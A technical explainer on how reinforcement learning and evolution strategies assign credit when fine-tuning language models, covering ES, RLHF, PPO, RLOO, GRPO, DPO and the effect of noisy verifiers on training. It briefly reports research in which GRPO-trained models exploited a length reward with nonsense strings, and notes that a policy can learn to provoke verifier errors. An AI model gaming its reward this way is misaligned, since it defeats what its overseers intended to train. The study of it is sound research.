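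Most of this movement may be harmless. Suppose the score depends on only r directions, with the same curvature in each, and is flat in all the others. A direction here can be any combination of parameters. Noise in the flat directions then has no effect on the score, and with small perturbations and the best step size, each update removes a share

K/(K + r + 1)

of the excess error on average. The number of parameters doesn't appear in this formula. With a population of 30, the share is 23% if 100 directions matter and 3% if 1,000 do. If all four billion matter, it is less than one part in 100 million. For K = 1 and r = M × N_eff, the formula is the one for the songbird's task.

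Qiu and colleagues suggest only that this low effective dimension "perhaps" explains their result. *Neural Thickets* (2026) collects some support for this explanation. Aghajanyan and colleagues found in 2020 that fine-tuning often works even when it can change the parameters only within a small random subspace. In 2026, Morris and colleagues reported learning mathematical tasks by changing just 13 parameters, and Liang and colleagues found that a few directions dominate the improvements in reward. However, the first two results show that a few directions are enough to learn a task, not that random movement in all the others is harmless.

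Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small language model from scratch, with populations from 2 to 1,048,576. Small populations did much worse than large ones on the same data. With the largest population, the model did slightly better than a network of similar dimensions trained with backpropagation, but training took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The small untrained model needed a far larger population than a pretrained model with billions of parameters, which suggests that pre-training makes small populations sufficient. Malladi and colleagues also credit pre-training for MeZO's success.

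Hoy and colleagues tested the idea more directly. If the score were completely flat, ES would wander at random, and after T updates it would typically be a distance of

α × √(Td/K)

from its starting point. Their settings give about 87 after 100 updates on Countdown, and the measured distance was 87.28. GRPO had moved only 1.00 and was about as accurate. Models part of the way between the two solutions also worked well, so the score is nearly flat along the line that connects them.

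This is good evidence that ES mostly wanders, but it doesn't establish that only a few directions matter. From the growth of the distance, Hoy and colleagues estimate that 96.4% of the dimensions behave as flat in Qwen3 and 102.4% in a Llama model. The second figure is too high by at least 2.4 percentage points, since the share can't exceed 100%. Even if only 4% of four billion dimensions aren't flat, that is still 160 million, and if that many directions mattered equally, a population of 30 would make almost no progress. The low-dimensional explanation still seems likely to be right for fine-tuning, but mainly because ES works at all with such small populations.

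### What the wandering damages

Weight changes that barely affect a model's Countdown score can still affect its other abilities. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown with ES and with GRPO, and measured its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. ES nearly reached its best Countdown score after about 200 iterations, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that, to about 10% below its best level. Under GRPO, it stayed stable. After 500 iterations, ES had changed the weights about 1,000 times as much as GRPO had.

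Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3 on four tasks in a row. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under ES and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. Its score on a test of following instructions rose 2.2 points under ES and fell 1.3 points under GRPO. ES did more damage in a single run with a three-billion-parameter Llama model. As the model learned the three later tasks, its Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% under ES but rose slightly under GRPO.

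How far the weights move is a poor guide to how much behaviour changes on the trained task. After training on Countdown alone, the model's answers to Countdown questions had changed less under ES than under GRPO, as measured by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same text. The larger changes under ES appeared on other tasks. Training on mathematics changed the answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 units under ES and 0.01 under GRPO, averaged over three runs.

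By the distance formula, a larger population or an earlier stop should reduce how far the model moves. A larger population needs more trials per update, and stopping earlier gives up some accuracy on the new task. The formula also implies that an uninformative reward does as much damage as a good one. ES divides the scores by their standard deviation, so even purely random scores would move the model about 87 units in 100 updates.

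### Noise over a whole response

Reinforcement learning samples every token, so credit gets noisier as responses get longer. ES, as Qiu and colleagues use it, samples one perturbation of the parameters before the response begins, and the perturbed model then always picks its most probable token. All the randomness comes from that one sample, whatever the response's length, and the score applies to the perturbation as a whole. Weight perturbation has the same advantage over node perturbation in long trials.

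Averaging over many responses reduces the noise from false verdicts, but lengthening each response does not, because a response receives only one verdict however long it is. Suppose a faulty verifier reverses 20% of its verdicts at random. The error in a single verdict has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. If each perturbed model answers 200 questions, the error in its average score has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The false verdicts also shrink a true difference of five points between two models to three, so the noise is about as large as the difference that evolution strategies (ES) must detect.

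Some questions are also harder than others, which adds noise to the rewards. Sarkar and colleagues remove this noise by giving all the perturbed models the same questions and subtracting the population's average reward on each question before averaging over questions.

Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, but ES may be slower to exploit them. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for the length of its answers, with the highest reward for matching the length of the shortest correct answer. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless a strong enough penalty kept them close to the original model. Models trained with ES gave sensible answers without this penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that sampling every token at random gives GRPO more chances to find a symbol that exploits the reward. ES also favours a change only if the models around it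 score well on average, and a trick that works for one exact set of parameters may fail for its neighbours. However, the experiment used only one model and one simple reward, and ES could still exploit a flaw that all the neighbouring models can exploit.

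## How RLHF spreads one score over a whole response

Evolution strategies score a whole set of perturbed parameters, whereas the usual algorithms for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) score one response and use that score to update the probability of every token in it. This section follows one human comparison from the rater to the weights.

### From a comparison to a score

In the earlier example, a person preferred a long answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa as South Africa's president to the short answer "Jacob Zuma". Suppose the reward model currently gives the long answer a score of 0.2 and the short one 0.7. By the formula from the first section, known as the Bradley-Terry model, the long answer then has only a 38% chance of winning. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the loss

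loss = −ln σ(r₊ − r₋), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

Here r₊ is the score of the preferred answer and r₋ the score of the other. The loss is 0.97 in the example and would approach zero if the long answer led by a wide margin. Each training step raises r₊ and lowers r₋ in proportion to 0.62, the probability the reward model gave to the wrong outcome. If the long answer had led by three points, this factor would be 0.05. Backpropagation computes how much each of the reward model's weights contributed to the two scores.

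Only the difference between the scores matters, so developers have to choose the zero point. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, shifted the scores so that answers written by people averaged zero.

### From a score to an update

The policy now writes a new answer, and the reward model scores the finished text. Each token counts as an action with its own reward, but most of these rewards contain no judgment of the answer. The reward for token y_t is

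−β ln[π(y_t)/π_ref(y_t)], plus the score r if y_t is the last token.

Here π is the token's probability under the current policy, π_ref is its probability under the reference model (usually the model before reinforcement learning), and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.07 from the reward for a token whose probability has doubled and adds 0.07 for one whose probability has halved. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already combined a learned score with a similar penalty. The penalty varies from token to token, but it measures only how far the policy has moved from the reference model, not whether the change improved the answer.

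A token can't affect rewards that came before it. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that leaving those rewards out of the token's update doesn't change the update on average. This would help if rewards arrived throughout the response, but the score arrives at the end, so every token still receives all of it.

An advantage is an estimate of how much better a choice did than the policy's average at that point. If A_t is the advantage of token t and e_t is a parameter's eligibility for that token, the update is

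change in parameter = step size × (A₁e₁ + A₂e₂ + … + A_Te_T).

InstructGPT used PPO, an algorithm that estimates a separate advantage for each token. It does this using a critic, a second model that predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. PPO also takes several training steps on the same responses and limits how far those steps can change each token's probability. With a limit of 20%, for example, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%.

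The critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory. Simpler methods omit the critic and give every token of a response the same advantage, which is called response-level credit.

### RLOO, GRPO and DPO

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a mathematics problem and a verifier gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0.

Leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO) compares each reward with the average of the others:

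A_i = R_i − (average reward of the other responses).

The correct answer gets 1 − 0 = 1, and each wrong one gets 0 − 1/3 ≈ −0.33. The baseline doesn't depend on the response it applies to, so by Williams's proof the average update still follows the gradient. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lists this property and the memory savings as the method's advantages.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by its standard deviation:

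A_i = (R_i − mean)/(standard deviation).

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each failed one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. This uses the population standard deviation, as *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) does. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n would give 1.5 and −0.5. GRPO also moves the penalty for diverging from the reference model out of the reward and into the loss, so the penalty doesn't affect the advantages.

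Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses neither a separate reward model nor new responses. It relies on a mathematical fact about the objective of RLHF, which is to maximize the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β). We can therefore read the score off the policy:

r(y) = β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + a constant that depends only on the prompt.

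Putting this into the reward model's loss cancels the constant and leaves a loss that depends only on the policy:

loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)] − β ln[π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋)]).

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so σ is 1/2. Every token of the preferred answer then effectively gets an advantage of β/2, and every token of the rejected answer gets −β/2. With β = 0.1, these are 0.05 and −0.05. We can apply DPO to the group of four by pairing the correct answer with each of the three failures, so each token of the correct answer gets 0.05 three times.

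| Method | Correct answer | Each failed answer |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1 | −0.33 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| DPO with three pairs, at the start | 0.15 | −0.05 |

For this group, all three methods give the correct answer three times as much credit as each failure gets blame, so they differ only in scale.

The scale of the advantages matters when training covers many questions. With right-or-wrong rewards, the case *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) treats, GRPO gives a correct answer an advantage of √((1 − q)/q) and a failed one −√(q/(1 − q)), where q is the share of correct answers in the group. A single success among 64 answers gets 7.9, while each success in an evenly split group gets 1. As Lambert points out, questions with nearly all correct or nearly all incorrect answers get larger advantages. With large groups, GRPO in effect maximizes the average of 2·arcsin √p instead of the average success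 rate p, so it puts about five times as much weight on a question with a 1% success rate as on one with a 50% success rate. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, their rewards don't differ and GRPO makes no change.

The original GRPO also averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses. Each token of a 100-token failure then gets −0.0058, and each token of a 1,000-token failure gets −0.00058. This can push the policy toward longer failures and shorter correct answers. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that most training libraries now average over all the tokens in the group, which weights each token equally and is closer to Williams's rule.

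### Blame for sound steps

Suppose one of the failed answers contains nine sound steps and then an arithmetic slip. GRPO gives every token in that answer −0.58, including those in the sound steps. It would also give 1.73 to each token of a pointless detour in the correct answer.

Part of this misplaced credit cancels within the group. If all four answers begin with the same sentence, each of its tokens gets 1.73 once and −0.58 three times, which adds up to zero when all tokens have equal weight. If the correct answer and one failure then share a second sentence, while the other two failures share a different one, each token in the first of these sentences gets a total of 1.73 − 0.58 = 1.15, and each token in the other gets −1.15. Comparing responses to the same question thus assigns some temporal credit where they diverge. But long responses soon diverge completely, and from then on each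 response's tokens all get the same number.

More of it can cancel over many groups. Take a sound step that the policy includes in half its answers, and suppose the answer is correct 40% of the time with the step and 10% of the time without it. In 100 answers, the results are on average as follows, using the same advantages of 1.73 and −0.58:

| | Correct | Failed | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
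| With the step | 20 | 30 | +17.3 |
| Without the step | 5 | 45 | −17.3 |

The step receives negative credit in 60% of the answers that contain it, but its total credit is positive because answers without it fail even more often.

The less a step changes the success rate, the more answers it takes for the noise in its average update to fall to the size of the signal. If the overall success rate is 25%, the policy includes the step half the time, and the step changes the success rate by d, this takes about 0.75/d² − 1 answers.

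| Effect of the step on the success rate | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 30 percentage points | about 7 |
| 10 points | about 74 |
| 1 point | about 7,500 |
| 0.1 point | about 750,000 |

*DeepSeekMath* used batches of 1,024 responses. If every response in a batch offered the same choice, a step would have to be worth at least 2.7 percentage points for its signal to match the noise. Most steps in a long response are probably worth less than that, so a single batch changes their probabilities largely at random. These errors can cancel over many batches if the updates are small and the same kind of choice keeps coming up.

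When a model is trained on outcomes alone, the only evidence about a step is the difference in outcomes between responses with it and without it. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that more samples therefore don't help if the step makes no difference to the outcome. If a model always notices and corrects a certain mistake, the mistake doesn't lower its success rate, so the model can't learn from the reward to avoid it.

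The problem is worse for sound steps that occur only in failures. Suppose ten of the 100 answers start on a better method that the model can't yet carry through. All ten fail, so the tokens that choose the method get a total of −5.8, and more samples only make this result more certain. The update is correct for the current policy, which does better when it avoids the method. But it also makes the model less likely to practise the method, which might have become the best choice once the model had learned to finish it. If every answer in a group fails, as on a problem that no method solves yet, GRPO penalizes none of them.

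### One score, but not one update

Every token in a response gets the same score, but the update differs from weight to weight. Suppose a failed response has two tokens, and one weight has eligibilities of 0.4 and −0.3 for them while another has −0.2 and 0.1. The sums are 0.1 and −0.1. Multiplying both by −0.58 changes the first weight by −0.058 and the second by +0.058, before the step size. The same negative factor lowers the first weight and raises the second because raising the first would have made the failed response more likely, while raising the second would have made it less likely.

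Backpropagation calculates these eligibilities exactly, which is why RLHF isn't Friedberg's scheme, in which every instruction of a successful program got the same credit.

Even when every token has the same advantage, their logits change by different amounts, because likely tokens have small eligibilities. An advantage of −0.58 changes the logit of a token with probability 0.99 by only −0.006, but changes it by −0.41 if the probability is 0.3. Predictable tokens, such as the second half of a word, therefore get less of the blame than tokens where the policy might have chosen something else, but this doesn't identify the particular choice that caused the failure.

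### The evidence from short answers

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that RLHF doesn't need a separate advantage for each token. Only the finished response gets a score, so they treated the whole response as one action. They trained models with about seven billion parameters to summarize posts and to hold helpful and harmless (HH) conversations. GPT-4 compared the models' responses with reference answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

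| Method | Credit | Summaries | HH, Pythia model | HH, Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | Response | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE with average past reward | Response | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient with learned baseline | Token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | Token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | Response | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO beat PPO by 10 to 32 points. Ahmadian and colleagues attribute the simpler methods' success to the pre-trained model, which concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, so the updates are less noisy than the number of possible tokens suggests. In their tests, PPO's limit on changes in probability applied less than 5% of the time, and removing it did no harm. The more PPO relied on the critic's predictions instead of the actual score, the less reward it earned.

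The largest gap, however, is poor evidence about credit. On the Llama model, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens and RLOO's averaged 60.6, so this PPO run probably went wrong in some other way. RLOO also learned from four responses per prompt. Comparing the second and third rows is a fairer test of response-level credit, because both methods use one response per prompt and neither limits the changes in probability. Response-level credit was ahead by 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points, but with 1,000 test prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so these differences could be due to chance.

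In this experiment, response-level credit did about as well as token-level credit from a learned baseline. Accurate token-level credit might still help, but the experiment couldn't test it because none was available. The answers were also short, with the whole context limited to 512 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about reasoning over thousands of tokens.

Ahmadian and colleagues also tested RAFT, which trains only on the best response to each prompt and ignores the rest, much as reward-inaction ignores penalties. With the same number of responses per prompt, RLOO's responses won more comparisons than RAFT's in every test. Penalizing whole responses therefore seems to have helped, even though it must have penalized some good tokens.

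### Theoretical results on outcomes and steps

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compared learning from a reward for every step with learning from the total alone. The learner has N recorded sequences of H steps each. It looks for a function that assigns a reward to each step, choosing the one whose sums best match the recorded totals. Jia and colleagues prove that when the learner uses this function to predict the average reward of a new policy, the error is at most on the order of

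H^(3/2) × √(C × ln(M/δ)/N),

where M is the number of candidate functions, one of which must be correct, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some state and how often the recorded data contain that action in that state.

Suppose there are 20 steps with two actions each, the state is just the step number, and the recorded choices are random. A policy that always takes the first action takes it twice as often as it appears in the data, so C is 2. The policy's whole sequence appears in only one of every 2²⁰ recorded sequences, or about one in a million. The theorem shows that covering the separate steps is enough even when only totals are available, though it increases the amount of data needed by a factor of H³, which is 8,000 here.

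The proof works because different sequences pass through the same states. Suppose the fitted rewards are too high before some state and too low after it. For the totals to match, the two errors must cancel for every beginning and ending that meet at that state, so they also cancel when a new policy combines a beginning and an ending in a new way.

A language model's responses rarely meet in this way. The state is all the text so far, so once two responses differ in one token, they never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing DPO, that coverage of steps then reduces to coverage of whole responses. With just two plausible tokens at each of 500 positions, C can reach 2⁵⁰⁰. Step rewards would have the same poor coverage, so the two kinds of feedback remain comparable under the theorem, but it doesn't explain how either could work. The theorem would be more useful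 if we could treat differently worded arguments that reach the same equation as the same state.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that labels for individual steps cut the number of examples needed by a factor of about 6.7 for 20-step chains and 21.7 for 100-step chains. Savings this large would be compatible with the theorem, which ignores factors such as H³. But both figures equal the number of steps divided by its natural logarithm, so they may reflect a formula more than independent measurements.

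Jia and colleagues assume that the data already exist. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that collects its own data. If the states and actions that its possible policies visit overlap enough, the paper's algorithm needs only about H times as much data with total rewards as a standard algorithm needs with a reward for each step. The guarantee doesn't cover RLOO or GRPO, because the algorithm is not a version of either.

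Chen and colleagues also construct a problem in which learning from totals is far harder than learning from step rewards, even though there are only two steps. The rewards depend on d unknown numbers. With step rewards, a learner needs a number of trials that grows roughly as d². With totals alone, the number grows exponentially with d. Learning from totals here is as hard as finding an unknown direction in d dimensions when every choice that isn't close to it earns the same reward.

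### Whole responses and whole turns

Recent work on agents also treats the whole response in each turn as one action. In *SeeUPO*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) analysed when the common algorithms reliably improve the policy. They found that RLOO is guaranteed to converge to the best policy when there is only one turn, but GRPO is not.

GRPO's problem comes from combining a group average with PPO's limit on changes in probability. Suppose that 25% of answers to a question succeed, but one answer has reached a point from which 80% succeed. If the choice of next token makes no difference, every possible token has an average reward of 0.8, and subtracting the group's average of 0.25 leaves 0.55. Under REINFORCE, the resulting updates cancel because every token gets the same 0.55 on average. Under GRPO, the limit can stop the update for some tokens before others, so the updates no longer cancel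 exactly. Treating the whole response as one action removes the problem, because the only starting point is then the prompt, for which the group average is the right baseline. Hu and colleagues show that the guarantee also requires dropping the division by the group's standard deviation.

With several turns, where each turn starts depends on the earlier ones, and no method in Hu and colleagues' comparison offered a guarantee without a critic. PPO's guarantee assumes a perfect critic, which isn't available in practice. Their method, SeeUPO, keeps one action per turn but updates the turns separately, starting with the last. Training on each earlier turn then favors what works with the improved later turns. This addresses the problem of a sound first step being penalized because the model can't yet complete the steps that follow.

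Hu and colleagues tested SeeUPO on two benchmarks for agents that use tools. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with it succeeded in 60.8% of attempts on average. The reported relative gains of 43% to 55% imply that the other methods reached about 39% to 42%. Some of the other methods' training runs collapsed, so part of the gain may come from stability rather than better credit assignment. Hu and colleagues also compared orders of updating the turns, and the reverse order worked best. This is more direct evidence that the division of credit between turns matters.

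## What random errors in the reward do to training

RLOO, GRPO and SeeUPO differ in how they assign credit from a verdict, but all treat the verdict as correct. Verifiers are often wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports error rates for one set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

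The faulty wire reversed an automaton's verdicts with the same probability for good and bad actions, so one error rate described it. A verifier's error rates on wrong and correct answers can differ, so we describe it with two. The false-positive rate, FP, is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and the false-negative rate, FN, is the share of correct answers it rejects.

### Youden's J

A correct answer earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − FN, and a wrong answer earns it with probability FP. The difference between these probabilities is Youden's J:

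J = 1 − FP − FN.

It is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. If random errors reverse a share f of all verdicts, it is 1 − 2f.

If the errors are random, the average verdict is FP for a wrong answer and FP + J for a correct one. The FP term is the same for every response, so by Williams's baseline argument it has no effect on the average update. The remaining term is J times the reward from a perfect verifier, so random errors multiply every parameter's average update by J. The direction of the average update stays the same as long as J is above zero, however many parameters or tokens share the verdict.

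The noise doesn't shrink with the signal. If half the answers are correct, the variance of the verdicts stays close to 0.25 with either verifier, so the number of responses needed for the signal to match the noise grows by a factor of about 1/J². This factor is 1.2 for the rule-based checker and 4 for the language model.

### How fast the success rate changes

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how GRPO changes a model's success rate on a single question. Let p be the probability of a correct answer, η the step size and σ the standard deviation of the verdicts. With small steps and large groups,

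rate of change of p = η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]².

Only J can be negative, so it alone determines whether p tends to rise or fall. If J is positive, p rises towards 1. If J is zero, p changes only by chance, and if J is negative, p falls towards 0. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change the rate of learning but not its "fate", unless the errors are so common that J is no longer positive.

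The reward-inaction automaton follows a similar equation. If its two actions are answering correctly and answering wrongly, their penalty probabilities are FN and 1 − FP. These differ by J, so the automaton's drift is a·p(1 − p)·J.

GRPO's equation also divides by σ, because of how GRPO scales its advantages, and has a second factor of p(1 − p), because a language model adjusts logits, whereas the automaton adjusts the probability itself. Raising a logit by a small amount δ raises the probability by about p(1 − p)δ. For example, raising the logit by 0.1 adds about 0.025 to a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.001 to a probability of 0.01. The average change in the logit already contains p(1 − p), and converting it to a change in probability multiplies it by p(1 − p) again.

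Learning is therefore very slow on questions that the model almost always gets wrong. At a success rate of 1%, the automaton's drift is 25 times weaker than at 50%, and the drift of a learner that adjusts logits would be about 640 times weaker. With a perfect verifier, GRPO reduces this last factor to about 127, because σ is small when nearly all the answers are wrong and dividing by it enlarges the advantages.

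False verdicts undo much of that recovery by keeping σ large. Suppose FP is 0.1 and FN is 0.2, so J is 0.7. On a question with a 50% success rate, learning runs at 70% of the speed it would have with a perfect verifier. That falls to 23% at a success rate of 1%, and to 17% at 99%. Rad and colleagues suggest that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps, but this is true only for questions of medium difficulty.

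### The test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues then trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write Python programs. They used about 10,000 problems, reversed some of the verdicts at random, and ran each setting five times without a KL penalty. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems. After two passes through the training problems, the results were as follows:

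| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction changes where the equation predicts, and for positive J the gain is roughly proportional to J. A perfect verifier added 8.0 points, so a J of 0.7 should add 5.6 and a J of 0.3 should add 2.4. The measured gains were 5.8 for a J of 0.7, and 3.2 and 1.8 for a J of 0.3. These results are consistent with noise slowing training, but they don't establish that the noisy runs would eventually catch up, because training stopped while those runs were still improving.

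At a J of 0.3, false negatives did less harm than false positives. Rad and colleagues see this as support for their result on the last stage of learning, but that result favours a verifier with no false negatives. According to the equation, the share of wrong answers eventually falls as 1/t² if there are no false negatives and only as 1/t if there are some, where t is the number of steps.

The division by σ is a better explanation. At a success rate of 12.8%, a verifier that rejects 70% of correct answers accepts few answers, so σ is small and the advantages are large. By the equation, the model should at first learn 2.3 times as fast as with a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers. With the groups of eight that Rad and colleagues used, the factor is about 1.25. This difference in speed reverses once the model gets more than half its answers right, but average accuracy never got that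 high here. The measured difference is only 1.4 points, so part of it may be chance.

The equation predicts the speed of the collapse poorly. With a J of −0.1, the success rate should have changed about 15 times more slowly than with a perfect verifier, but it fell by 12.6 points. Rad and colleagues point out that their software gave a reward of zero to any response that exceeded the length limit. If the failing model wrote longer responses, more of its correct answers would have gone unrewarded, which would have lowered J further.

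### Errors that a whole group shares

Other experiments found much smaller losses. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 374 simple programming problems, each with three tests. The reward was the share of tests passed. The model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and with some probability, all the test results for all 16 were reversed at once. The table compares the average score near the end of training with the 89.0% the model reached with correct test results.

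| Chance of reversal | J | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 0.8 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The intervals are wide because each setting had only three to six runs. They also cover only the variation between runs on the same 90 test problems, so the uncertainty about new problems is larger. These results are compatible with a loss of two or three points at 20% noise.

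Plesner and colleagues also compared four ways of distributing a 10% error rate. The scores at the end of training, in per cent, were as follows:

| What reverses together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all results correct) | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| All tests for all 16 programs | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| One test for all 16 programs | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| All tests for one program | 86.3 | 83.5 |
| One test for one program | 85.2 | 86.4 |

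Errors shared by the whole group did less damage than separate errors in both models, though several of these figures come from only one or two runs. Plesner and colleagues offer an algebraic explanation for the difference. Reversing every verdict in a group turns each advantage into its exact negative. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is 1 − 2f times the correct one. Separate errors can instead scramble the ranking of the responses.

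But the average advantages hardly differ. In the earlier group, with one correct answer and three wrong ones, GRPO gives the correct answer an advantage of 1.73. If there is a 10% chance that all four verdicts are reversed together, its average advantage is 1.39. If each verdict has its own 10% chance of reversal, the average is about 1.35.

A more likely reason is the effect of errors on groups whose responses are all equally good. If all 16 responses are correct, GRPO makes no change, even if every verdict is reversed, because the rewards are still equal. Independent errors, however, reverse at least one verdict in 81% of such groups. If exactly one correct response is rejected, it gets an advantage of −3.87. These errors average out, but they add noise from questions that would otherwise have added none. As the model improves, more of its groups contain only correct responses.

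Real reward errors are partly shared between responses to the same question. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's failures on eight responses to one question, although the question's difficulty may explain some of it. An error in the answer key affects every response in the group and recurs each time the question comes up. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time, so their results don't cover recurring errors.

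### Why the studies disagree

Gupta and Joshi report a more striking case of tolerance, in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, giving a J of 0.2. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But a Llama 3.1 model collapsed when rewards were reversed on only 30% of the questions.

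Zhu and Kang (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Training on noisy data gave 8–10% lower accuracy than training on clean data. Training on entirely wrong data did no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the right format. Given several attempts at each problem, models trained on noisy data solved fewer problems than the model they started from.

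The kind of error explains much of the conflict. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhu and Kang made their false answer keys from the model's own wrong answers. If the whole key is wrong in this way, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts some wrong ones, so J is negative. The errors also aren't random, because the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer that the model already tends to give. The average reward on the noisy data was 149% higher, and the model's choices became less varied. The policy can learn to cause this kind of error, so the result is weak evidence about random errors.

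Supposedly useless data can also contain correct labels. Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of the labels in one collection of answers meant to be wrong were correct.

The amount of training also matters. With a J of 0.2, Lv's Qwen model made about 95% of the improvement it made with correct rewards, and Plesner's made about 79%. With a J of 0.3, Rad's model made only 23–40%. Plesner's runs with correct rewards had typically reached their best score before the end of training, so runs slowed by errors had time to catch up. Rad's runs were still improving when they stopped, so a slowdown looks like a lower final accuracy.

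A KL penalty can make that loss permanent. If correct answers earn a reward of 1, the best policy under the RLHF objective has e^(1/β) times the reference model's odds of answering correctly. Random errors reduce this factor to e^(J/β). Suppose the reference model succeeds 25% of the time and β is 0.25. The best policy then succeeds 95% of the time with a perfect verifier, but only 71% of the time if J is 0.5. More training doesn't help, because the errors shrink the reward and leave the penalty unchanged. Lowering β to 0.125 would restore the 95%. Rad and colleagues also find that a KL penalty makes the success rate settle between 0 and 1.

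Clipping, PPO's limit on changes in probability, also affects the outcome. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues with a fixed amount of training, a KL penalty and no clipping, in which random errors lowered results by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy result by about six points. Clipping can also produce systematic changes when the verdicts contain no information. Plesner and colleagues show that if the verdicts are reversed for half of all groups, the average update is zero only while the probabilities stay within the limit, and that updates push them back once they pass it.

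The last difference is the base model. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that models tolerate noisy rewards best on tasks that already suit them, and that some improve on such tasks even with random rewards. That improvement can't come from information in the reward, so it is poor evidence that training withstands errors. In Plesner's experiment, some of the improvement came from a penalty, always applied correctly, for leaving out the program. Even at 50% noise, the average best score was 59.9%, up from 48.7% before training.

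J, which was 0.4, also doesn't fully explain Llama's collapse. In Plesner's experiment, the same model's score peaked at 65.8% and then fell to 50.5% even with correct rewards. Random errors may have triggered an instability that was already there.

### Correcting the reward

If we know the error rates, we can undo their effect on the average reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose replacing each verdict r with

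(r − FP)/(1 − FP − FN).

They call this the backward correction. With FP at 0.1 and FN at 0.2, an acceptance becomes (1 − 0.1)/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejection becomes (0 − 0.1)/0.7 = −0.14. The averages are then right again:

- A correct answer gets 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1.
- A wrong answer gets 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.

The correction can't identify which verdicts were false. It multiplies the signal and the noise by the same amount, so the model needs as many responses as before. With a suitable baseline, it has the same effect as multiplying the step size by 1/J. It is more useful when training includes a KL penalty, because it restores the intended balance between reward and penalty, and when a model learns from several verifiers with different error rates.

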